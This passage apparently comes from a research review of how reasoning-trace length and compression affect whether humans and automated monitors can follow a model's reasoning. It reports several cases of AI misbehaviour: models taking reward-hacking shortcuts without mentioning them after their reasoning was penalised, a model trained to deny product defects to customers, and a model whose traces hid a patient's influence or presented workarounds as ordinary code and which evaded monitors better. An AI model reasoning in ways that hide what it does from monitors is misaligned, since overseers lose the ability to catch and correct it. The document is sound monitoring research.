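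The baker's long but incomplete trace shows why one score isn't enough. If the prompt had included a hint that the answer was 84, and the trace had begun by mentioning it, the trace would have passed the hint test but still left out the 6 dropped rolls.

A monitor doesn't need every step, though. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is slightly incomplete, but any monitor that knows this fact can follow it. The patient's sex in Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis task is a different sort of gap, because a monitor can't tell from general knowledge whether it influenced a particular diagnosis.

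Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, go further and argue that leaving out a hint often means that a trace is incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no trace can record all of a model's computation. To test this, they had small models answer the same hinted question many times and looked only at attempts that gave the hinted answer. If *c* out of *n* such traces mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen traces mentions it is

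1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. If one trace in ten mentions the hint, for example, someone who reads five of the ten has a 50% chance of finding it.

When the hint came from a professor, this chance rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 traces. It rose more slowly for two Llama models and stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares, more traces made almost no difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that traces often omitted the professor's hint only because of compression, while omitting the other hints may reflect real unfaithfulness.

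The 90% figure is for 16 traces taken together, so someone who read only one could still miss the hint most of the time. If all the questions were alike, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would mention it at least once in 16 traces about 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava also used more traces rather than longer ones, because a model with a larger token budget may stop early, and forcing it to continue may make it behave unnaturally.

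### How both findings can hold

A longer trace gives a model more opportunities to mention a factor, but how much the extra length helps depends on how likely the model is to mention that factor at all. The figures below are invented and use the same probability of a mention for every 1,000 tokens, whereas real traces are less regular.

| Chance of a mention per 1,000 tokens | 1,000-token trace | 4,000-token trace | 8,000-token trace |
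|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 83% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Longer traces reveal much more in the first row, as OpenAI found on average, but little or nothing more in the other two, as with Zaman and Srivastava's metadata hints. A 1,000-token trace from a model in the first row also reveals more than an 8,000-token trace from one in the second. A comparison between models can therefore show no benefit from length even if each model's longer traces reveal more. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* that one model can write longer traces than another and be much less monitorable.

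Whether a trace mentions a piece of information depends partly on whether the model needs to write it down. In a long enough calculation, the model has to write intermediate results in the trace, and a monitor can use them to tell which method it chose. But a model can follow a professor's suggestion without mentioning it. Gema and colleagues make a similar point about their own tests, where tailoring an answer may take so little reasoning that the model doesn't need to write it down. Longer traces should therefore be more dependable evidence of how a model did a hard calculation than of why it favoured one answer over another.

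The number of tokens a disclosure needs also varies. Lewis-Lim and colleagues observe that explaining a complex medical diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, but a model can acknowledge a user's influence in one sentence. A very short trace may not have room for the explanation but nearly always has room for the acknowledgment, so if the acknowledgment is missing, a higher token limit may not produce it.

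Someone who suspects that a factor in the prompt affected the answer can run the model several times with and without it, as the intervention tests do. This shows whether the factor changes the answer, even if it appears in no trace. But it works only for factors someone has thought to test, while a trace may reveal one that nobody suspected.

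## Can a reader find the errors and the steps that matter in a long trace?

A trace may contain clear evidence of a mistake, but a reader still has to notice the mistake and judge whether it affected the answer. Researchers have tested how well people and models do this, but most of the tests on people use texts far shorter than the traces reasoning models write.

### How length affects people's judgement

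In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted that people would judge medium-length outputs more accurately than short or long ones. Each of their 24 participants, who worked in fields such as finance and healthcare, judged 15 outputs from GPT-5. Every output analysed a critical-thinking test question and ended with a yes or no. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion but left the analysis unchanged. The researchers sorted the outputs, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged an output correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

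| Output | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71.5% (53 to 85) | 81.1% (72 to 88) | 79.5% (54 to 93) |
| Wrong | 24.5% (13 to 42) | 54.2% (36 to 71) | 30.7% (17 to 49) |

As predicted, participants did better with medium-length outputs, mainly when the outputs were wrong. They accepted most of the short and long wrong outputs, but only about half of the medium ones. However, the intervals overlap, and there were only seven wrong outputs, an average of just over two per length. The medium ones may have had more obvious errors.

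These outputs were also tidy explanations for users. The longest had 150 words, while R1 averages about 10,000 tokens on an AIME question. Every planted error was a conclusion that didn't follow from the analysis above it, but an error in a raw trace can be anywhere. A raw trace may also contradict itself several times before the model settles on an answer. The experiment is some evidence that more text doesn't automatically help people catch errors, but it doesn't show what length of trace is easiest to check.

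Whether people see any reasoning may matter more than how much they see. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared people who saw an AI's recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. In one phase, the researchers told participants that they had relevant information the AI lacked, which gave them grounds to overrule it. Seeing reasoning still raised their rate of agreement with the AI, from 77.3% without reasoning to 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

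### People checking individual steps

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 students to check solutions to school word problems. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps each, and nine of the ten solutions contained an error. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, found the faulty step 66.1% of the time and took about 65 seconds per solution. Because only one solution in ten was correct, they must have missed at least 18% of the errors. Students who saw the same steps as a diagram judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly and found 85.2% of the faulty steps, so a better layout can help readers without shortening the reasoning.

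But more structure doesn't always help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The reasoning averaged about four steps. All the original traces had correct answers, and the researchers planted errors in some. The table shows four of the formats.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located |
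|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but they also reported the most nonexistent errors in that format. These percentages are rough because each format received at most 50 judgements, split between correct and faulty traces, and only two formats had planted errors in factual questions.

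Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They were choosing among only four steps, so readers are unlikely to agree on the key step in a trace with several hundred.

Missing steps are especially hard to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people checked reasoning about moral scenarios and noticed omissions only 40% of the time, though they caught contradictions and invented facts more often. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors but no less likely to agree with the model. The baker's incomplete trace leaves out the 6 dropped rolls. Nothing in it is false until the last line, and a reader has to go back to the question to discover the omission.

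There is less evidence on raw traces. In *ReTrace* (2025), people who read them correctly judged whether the answer was right in 17 of 18 cases, but the questions were easy to check without the trace. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who diagnosed long traces said they felt overloaded and struggled to connect conclusions to their premises when the model corrected itself. Some examined the initial plan, some the key assumptions, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself.

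*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell how one part of a raw trace affects another. The researchers took traces that R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for easy school problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one had influenced it. Eighty people then tried to pick the influential sentence from four options. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and people who took longer did no better. Even the most popular choice was right on only 40% of the questions.

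In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the one that gave the length of a sprint. When that influential sentence was removed, the model began its next sentence by considering what to find first, but it might still have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later. The low scores therefore show that people can't predict how deleting a sentence changes the next one, but they are weaker evidence that people misjudge what led to the answer.

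People did better when asked to pick the step that mattered most to the final answer. In *GPO* (2025), 50 students picked the same step as an automated method between 44% and 88% of the time, again from four options. But the test had only five questions, and the other options were random steps, which may have been easy to rule out.

### Flawed arguments with acceptable conclusions

A reader who knows the right answer can catch many bad arguments from the conclusion alone. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as monitors can do more than that. They collected 237 solutions to 79 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and all the errors were the models' own. The lead author decided which step, if any, was the first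 false one, using labels from physicists and from a debate between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Eight monitors then read each solution, first without a reference answer and then with the correct one. The table shows how often they reported an error, averaged over the monitors. The figures for solutions with errors were calculated from the published averages.

| Solution | Number | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
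|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | About 65% | About 95% |
| Right answer, error in the reasoning | 24 | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, no error | 130 | 34% | 24% |

Knowing the correct answer helped monitors a lot when a solution's final answer was wrong. It did not help them find errors in solutions that reached the right answer, and may have made them worse at it, although the drop from 52% to 44% could be chance. A program that only compared final answers would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and raise no false alarms. Its average score would be higher than that of monitors who knew the correct answer, but it would miss all 24 faulty solutions that reached the right answer.

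To confirm that the monitors were relying on the conclusion, Yeadon and colleagues changed only the reference answer for each solution. When they presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, seven monitors flagged it 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no reference answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact faulty step without a reference answer. In 98 of those cases, the same monitor judged the solution free of errors when given the false answer. Giving the monitors false reference answers for sound solutions raised the flag rate by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

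Most of the 24 hidden errors did little damage. Some were in side remarks or in approaches the model later repaired or abandoned, and others were numerical slips too small to change the answer. The argument for the right answer failed in only two solutions. In one, a model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when the player adds a mute. It correctly answered that the frequency falls, but its argument was about the amplitude.

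Correct answers with invalid traces may become more common as problems get longer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models trained only on valid solutions to generated school problems. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. The researchers attribute the rise to problems beyond what the models had seen in training, so length alone may not be the cause.

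Finding exactly where an error is is harder than noticing that there is one, partly because the right location is debatable. Yeadon and colleagues' monitors identified the first false step in 26% of the faulty solutions without the answer and in 38% with it. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

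### Scores for legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is close to completeness. In one of their examples, the task is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A trace with only the step √25 = 5 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25. A trace with all the arithmetic but no mention of Pythagoras' theorem gets 3 for coverage.

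On hard questions, five reasoning models scored 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. The verbose R1 got 98.1% for coverage, and the much terser gpt-oss-120b got 96.7%. Emmons and colleagues consider most of the differences between models negligible. The few traces with low legibility were repetitive, circular or convoluted, so length can lower the score indirectly.

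The scores leave out much of what a reader needs to find errors. They cover only traces with correct answers, and dead ends don't affect them, even when one comes last. In another version of the triangle example, the trace finds the answer 5, rejects it because of an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and arrives at 2.92. The model still gives 5 as its final answer, so the trace gets full marks on both scales. The scores also don't measure faithfulness or show whether a model is trying to hide something. Because a model assigns them, rather than people reading the traces, they are only estimates of what a person could follow.

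*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives longer traces lower scores on one of its measures, which is 1 divided by the number of tokens. If we count words instead of tokens, the baker's terse trace would score about four times as high as the incomplete one, and the wordy trace would tie with the finely divided one. Other measures cover repetition, changes of direction, and whether a weaker model can finish the problem from a partial trace. That last measure comes closest to testing whether a reader can use the trace.

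### Which steps change the outcome?

Even a correct, readable trace may consist mostly of steps that made no difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by having the model continue the trace 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. They then calculate

importance = chance of the final answer after the step − chance before it.

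The final answer here is whatever answer the original trace ended with, right or wrong.

In one trace on a geometry problem, the model wondered whether it had misread the problem and decided to check again. This had no effect on the chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wondered whether it had put point A in the wrong place, and found a sign error. Before that step, about 52% of continuations reached the final answer, or 26 out of 50. After it, about 94% did, or 47 out of 50. The step's importance was therefore

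0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

Both steps begin with the model doubting its work, and a reader would have little reason to treat them differently.

A chance estimated from 50 continuations can easily be off by several percentage points. Du and colleagues therefore combine the results from neighbouring steps and call a step consequential only if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 points.

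The measure finds turning points in a trace, so it can miss steps that the answer depends on. If a model always solves the baker's problem, for example, working out that 4 × 12 = 48 has an importance of zero, because the model would have done that multiplication anyway.

In the main test, only 1.8% of the steps that a small Qwen3 model wrote with reasoning mode off were consequential, and the share was even lower with the mode on. Du and colleagues then had four Qwen models, including the one that wrote the traces, rate how important each step was. The best of the four did better than chance, but its score was about a ninth of the highest score that the measurement noise would have allowed.

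Training models for the task helped, mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked as most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in traces with wrong answers, compared with only 8% to 16% in traces with right answers. Wrong answers often appeared suddenly in the step that stated them, which may have made those steps easy to pick out. No people took part in this comparison, so it doesn't show how well a human expert would do.

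Nearly every trace on AIME had at least one consequential step, but the share was lower on the easier benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. When a model is already likely to solve a problem, no single step can improve its chances much. A reader of an easy problem's trace may therefore be looking for a consequential step that isn't there. This doesn't mean that the model could answer without a trace, because each of the 50 continuations includes its own reasoning.

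A cue in the prompt had a similar effect. Du and colleagues gave the small Qwen3 model 100 moral dilemmas from Scruples, with reasoning mode on. Without a cue, 58% of traces contained a consequential step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, 15% did, and the model gave the suggested verdict 95% of the time. In most of these traces, the cue had largely determined the answer before the model wrote anything, so no step changed the outcome much, even if it mentioned the cue. A reader could study the whole trace and learn little about why the model reached its verdict.

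The most elaborate parts of a trace aren't necessarily the most important, either. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examined models that wrote out many moves ahead in a board game. Removing the deep lookahead barely changed which move a model chose, though removing other parts of the reasoning could change it. The choice depended mostly on something simpler, so a reader might mistake the long sequences for evidence of careful planning.

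### The cost of a long trace to a reader

The most obvious problem with checking a long trace is the time it takes. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study took about 12 seconds per step with plain text. With reasoning mode on, the small Qwen3 model's AIME traces had a median of about 300 steps, so reading one of that length at the same rate would take about an hour. This is only a rough estimate, because the steps in the two studies aren't the same size and competition mathematics is harder to check than school arithmetic.

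A reader with limited time is also more likely to miss the important steps in a longer trace. Suppose two steps matter and the reader checks ten at random. The chance of seeing at least one of the two is 76% in a trace of 20 steps, 19% in one of 100 and 7% in one of 300. A good reader won't choose at random, but the disagreement about key steps suggests that people don't have a dependable way to choose better.

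The evidence that length causes misplaced trust is weaker. Seeing reasoning made people more likely to agree with an AI, but extensive reasoning had no more effect than brief reasoning. Some readers in the *ReTrace* study became more doubtful when a trace showed repeated hesitation and self-checking. Length itself may be less of a danger than the assumption that a long trace must include whatever influenced the answer.

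### Can automated monitors read everything?

Automated monitors can read 300 steps quickly and without tiring, so if they could check every step reliably, longer traces would mostly just cost more to check. The best monitors make this plausible. Without a reference answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the faulty physics solutions and only 4% of the sound ones. But the averages across all eight monitors were 62% and 34%, and some of the weaker monitors were barely better than chance. The solutions were also short and neatly numbered, with a median of 10 to 12.5 steps in the faulty ones, so even Fable 5's result may not hold for a raw trace with hundreds of steps.

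Some monitors have done worse on longer texts. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) found that models became worse at finding errors as traces grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. Those models are now old, and the longer traces may have come from harder problems. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on records of agents' work, and two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short sessions did not predict this drop, so a developer would have to test a monitor on sessions as long as those it will be used to check.

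Checking one step at a time doesn't solve the problem, because false alarms add up. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 22% of sound traces with 12 steps and in almost all of those with 300. Yeadon and colleagues' monitors found the first false step in 26% of faulty solutions when they read the whole solution, but in only 20% when they judged each step without seeing later ones.

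Even a monitor that reads perfectly can use only what the text contains. The readers in Du and colleagues' study saw every step but usually couldn't tell which ones had changed the outcome. Rerunning the model from different points in the trace gives better evidence, but at 50 per step, a 300-step trace needs about 15,000 continuations. This method also requires restarting the model partway through its own trace, which users of closed models can rarely do.

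## What is lost when models reason in fewer words?

Training a model to reason in fewer words changes what its trace contains, and so what a monitor can learn from it. Researchers who shorten traces mostly measure whether the answers are still right. But a trace can lose information that the answer didn't depend on, so a right answer doesn't guarantee that a reader can still work out how the model behaved.

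### What a length penalty keeps and drops

Suppose the baker's problem includes a remark that her assistant expects her to take in 84 euros, and this influences the model. The table uses invented figures to compare three traces the model might write. The second is the terse trace from earlier. The first adds the sentence "The assistant suggests 84, so I expect 84." The third leaves out 4 × 12 = 48, and without that step the model gets one answer in ten wrong. A right answer earns 1 point, and the length penalty subtracts 0.002 per word.

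| Trace | Words | Correct | Average reward, no penalty | Average reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps and the remark | 23 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.954 |
| Three steps | 15 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.970 |
| Two steps | 10 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.880 |

Without the penalty, the first two traces receive the same reward, so training favours neither. With the penalty, leaving out the remark increases the reward. The multiplication stays because dropping it would lower the reward through lost accuracy by more than the shorter trace would raise it. Rewarding correct answers and short traces therefore preserves the steps needed to reach the answer, but gives the model no incentive to keep text that only helps a reader.

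The steps needed to get an answer right also change as a model improves. If the model learns to get every answer right with two steps, the shortest of the three traces earns the highest reward, 0.980. Training then removes the multiplication too, and a developer who looks only at accuracy won't notice that it's missing.

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that a length penalty might cause a model to skip important reasoning steps. They distinguish between the necessity to reason in writing on hard enough tasks and the propensity to do so on easier ones, where the model doesn't have to. A length penalty should mostly reduce the propensity, which a monitor relies on to learn that a model followed a professor's hint or a user's opinion.

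Korbak and colleagues expect monitoring to remain useful for many of the most severe risks even if models become less inclined to write out their reasoning, because sabotage that involves planning ahead and avoiding detection probably requires a lot of reasoning. But some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models learn to do more internally.

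Shorter traces aren't always harder to monitor, though. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the tightest length cap was the most monitorable, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues concluded that training for efficiency does not always harm faithfulness or monitorability.

### Shortening traces and then repairing them

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured what a reader loses when a model's traces get shorter. They trained gpt-oss-120b, which was already fairly terse, for 200 steps on GPQA questions with a length penalty from Li, Duo and colleagues that applies only when all eight attempts at a question are correct. In a related test on GPQA questions, the median trace shrank from 681 tokens to 315 after 100 steps and 230 after 200.

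GPT-5.6 Luna then scored the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, using Emmons and colleagues' prompts. The researchers combined the two scores:

monitorability = √(legibility × coverage).

A perfectly legible trace with a coverage of 3 scores √12, or about 3.46. This score estimates whether a reader could follow the route to the answer. Unlike OpenAI's score, it doesn't test whether a monitor's predictions are right, so a trace that hides a hint's influence could still get the top score.

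On GPQA, the model used two-thirds fewer tokens but its score fell by only 8%, so a reader evidently didn't need much of the missing text. The score also fell on two other tests, neither of which the model had trained on. Accuracy dropped too, by 19 percentage points on AIME, though Anwar and colleagues call the loss slight. The length penalty applied only to questions the model had mastered, but the model presumably also reasoned more briefly on problems that needed more reasoning.

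The researchers then tried to repair the shortened traces with a second round of reinforcement learning. It used no correct answers and no monitor. The model attempted each question several times, and a trace earned more if it made its own output easier to predict than the other traces did:

reward = [log *p*(output given its own trace) − log (average *p*(output given each trace))] / output length.

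Suppose a model writes four traces for one question. After the first trace, it produces a certain output with a probability of 0.9, but after each of the other three, the probability of that output is only 0.3. The average is 0.45, so before dividing by the length of the output, the first trace earns

log(0.9 / 0.45) ≈ 0.69.

If the output had been equally likely after all four traces, the trace would have scored zero. The average score over many attempts estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which measures how much someone who knows the question learns about the output by reading the trace.

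A model could earn this reward in unhelpful ways, so Anwar and colleagues added two restrictions. They capped the reward for the most informative quarter of the traces, which directs training towards the others. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, because it might otherwise have turned its traces into a code that predicts the output well but that nobody else can read. A budget sets how much change the training allows.

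The table shows the results with the looser of two budgets. MMLU-Pro is a broad set of exam questions. The scores in the last row are calculated from the reported recovery percentages.

| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Score, GPQA | Score, AIME | Score, MMLU-Pro | Correct, GPQA | Correct, AIME | Correct, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.79 | 3.87 | 3.96 | 50.4% | 77.9% | 78.6% |
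| Shortened, 100 steps | 3.62 | 3.73 | 3.91 | 46.5% | 60.8% | 76.7% |
| Shortened, 200 steps | 3.48 | 3.63 | 3.87 | 44.3% | 58.8% | 75.5% |
| Shortened, 200 steps, then repaired | 3.66 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 46.6% | 64.2% | 76.7% |

On GPQA, the repair recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro, it recovered 42% of the score and kept 82% of the savings, and on AIME, it recovered 24% and kept 73%. Accuracy rose a little on all three tests, though on AIME it was still 14 points below the original.

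Stopping the compression earlier would have achieved much of this. The model after 100 steps and the repaired model had similar median trace lengths on GPQA (315 and 311 tokens) and almost identical accuracy, and the repaired model's score was only 0.04 higher. On AIME, the 100-step model had the higher score, although the repaired model solved more problems. The scores are also a little unstable. A separate comparison in the paper puts the repaired model at 3.47 on GPQA, below the compressed model's 3.48 in the main results. The judging presumably differed between the two comparisons, but that much variation between them matters when compression lowered the score by only 0.31.

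The evidence from actual monitors is stronger. Anwar and colleagues gave the same kind of training to a model that had learned to deny product defects to customers while keeping its reasons out of its trace. After the training, a monitor recognised 93.1% of the model's denials as deceptive, up from 39.5%, and the model denied defects in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%. They also trained DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. Monitors that read part of a trace became 3 to 11 percentage points better at predicting whether the model would answer a harmful request safely.

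But training for informative traces can also make them longer. When the researchers applied it to the original gpt-oss-120b, the average GPQA trace grew from 71 sentences to 115. On moral dilemmas with a suggested verdict, gpt-oss-20b's traces grew from 35 sentences to 78. The share of those traces with at least one consequential step, in Du and colleagues' sense, rose from 24% to 32%, though the confidence intervals overlap. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether such gains are compatible with concise reasoning.

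The reward also can't favour a trace for mentioning something that affects every attempt at a question equally, because it depends on differences between those attempts. If the assistant's remark led the model to answer 84 every time, a trace that mentioned the remark would make the answer no easier to predict than one that didn't. The training may therefore be least effective at getting traces to mention the strongest influences in a prompt.

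Anwar and colleagues could have rewarded the model directly whenever a monitor judged it correctly. In work they cite by MacDermott and colleagues, this method produced only limited and inconsistent gains. Developers using it must also decide in advance what the monitor should look for, and the model may learn what a particular monitor misses.

### Penalising what a trace mentions

A length penalty removes a remark about a shortcut only because the remark takes up space, but training can also penalise the remark for its content. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

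Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

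If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that looked for admissions would have missed about four times as many shortcuts, while someone who counted admissions would have seen them fall from 89 to 80 and thought that the model was improving. The traces still had some use, because most shortcuts got some mention.

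Google compared this with a similar run in which the training no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

The penalty targeted the trace's content, so the model could have avoided it at any length by not discussing the shortcut. The incident therefore can't show how much a length penalty would hide. It does confirm that a model can stop mentioning a behaviour without giving it up, which is possible whenever the model doesn't need to mention the behaviour to carry it out. Dragan and Popa use the incident to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

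### GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces

Models can also start to write less in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI tested Astra on the evaluations it had introduced in 2025, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and without encouraging Astra to avoid detection.

Monitors given only the reasoning trace did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, although the gap was smaller for longer traces. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. More of Astra's traces were also empty or nearly empty.

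The difference was largest when both models ran at medium effort, because Astra writes much less at that setting. It scored lower on almost every test. Comparing the models at equal length shows whether Astra's written reasoning is less informative, but a comparison at equal effort is closer to what a developer would experience after replacing one model with the other.

The gap largely closed among longer traces of equal length on three of the tests: secret side tasks, impossible programming tasks, and health questions with missing evidence. On these, the main problem was apparently that Astra wrote too little. In short traces on the programming tasks, Astra also tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

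Longer traces didn't close the gap on two other tests, one for destructive actions and one in which patients proposed their own diagnosis. In the diagnosis test, the patient's opinion measurably shifted Astra's answers, but the model's traces gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. GPT-5.6 Sol had improved on GPT-5.5 in this test, and Astra reversed some of that progress. Asking Astra for more reasoning would probably produce a longer justification that still didn't show how the patient's opinion had affected the answer.

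Some of the information missing from Astra's reasoning appeared in its final answers, which acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Monitors that saw only actions and answers also generally did better with Astra, though on closer inspection OpenAI attributed several of these gains to flaws in the tests or to unclear cases. Monitors that also saw the reasoning still did worse with Astra at most lengths, so the more open answers did not make up for the less informative reasoning.

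OpenAI released Astra partly because its alignment tests suggested the model misbehaves less. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The lower count is reassuring, but a model could also be flagged less often because it revealed less to the monitor. In adversarial tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at escaping detection, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning that a task required.

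Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results, which OpenAI did in Astra's system card. They also suggested that developers might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. Constantin adds that under the European Union's code of practice, the requested reporting becomes a filing with the EU's AI Office.

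### Reasoning without a written trace

A model that can solve a problem internally has less need to write out its reasoning. When OpenAI turned off Astra's reasoning completely, the model could do far more than its predecessors could in the same condition, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer and so leave no room for working in the answer itself. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning, measured by the time a person would need, may have increased about tenfold.

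OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with reasoning turned off, but the result matters for other settings because a model with this ability can also leave steps out of an ordinary trace. The trace might then look brief but complete, and a reader couldn't tell how much the model had worked out internally.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) uses two indirect measures of monitorability. One is what a model can do without a trace, and the other is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about how to write its trace, such as using only lowercase letters. Developers want controllability to be low, because a model that can shape its trace on request might also be able to shape it for a monitor.

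The study found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining do better without a trace, and that some changes in architecture also help. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can raise controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

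The link with perplexity makes sense, because much written text skips steps. To predict what comes after "29 + 57 =", a model has to do the addition within one forward pass. Training a model to predict text better therefore also trains it to calculate without writing out the steps. This can happen without any penalty on long traces, so Astra's short traces are not in themselves evidence that OpenAI used a strong length penalty.

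### Competing explanations

If general capability is the main cause, every developer that improves its models will run into the same problem. In December 2026, draganover made this case in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, which collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without writing out their reasoning. In the post, draganover calls on all leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The correlation can't fully separate perplexity from other things that improve between model generations, including architecture and training data quality.

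Others have focused on Astra's architecture. According to press reports, Astra is a looped Transformer, which runs some of its layers several times for each token. This lets it carry a result from a late layer back to an early one without writing a token. With enough loops, it could work through a long series of dependent steps without putting any of them in the trace.

Pachocki called the reporting confused. In a reply quoted in *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, he wrote that OpenAI's current models, including Astra, have a depth of computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4." *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this that Astra has three or four loops around a fairly shallow network. Raschka, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, also questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding reasoning.

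If Pachocki's figure is right, depth alone can't replace a long trace. Doubling the depth of a 100-layer model would let a result pass through 200 layers before the model writes a token, whereas a trace of 50 tokens could carry it through as many as 5,000. The extra depth might still be enough for a short calculation that an older model had to write down. The larger concern is that developers may add many more loops in future models.

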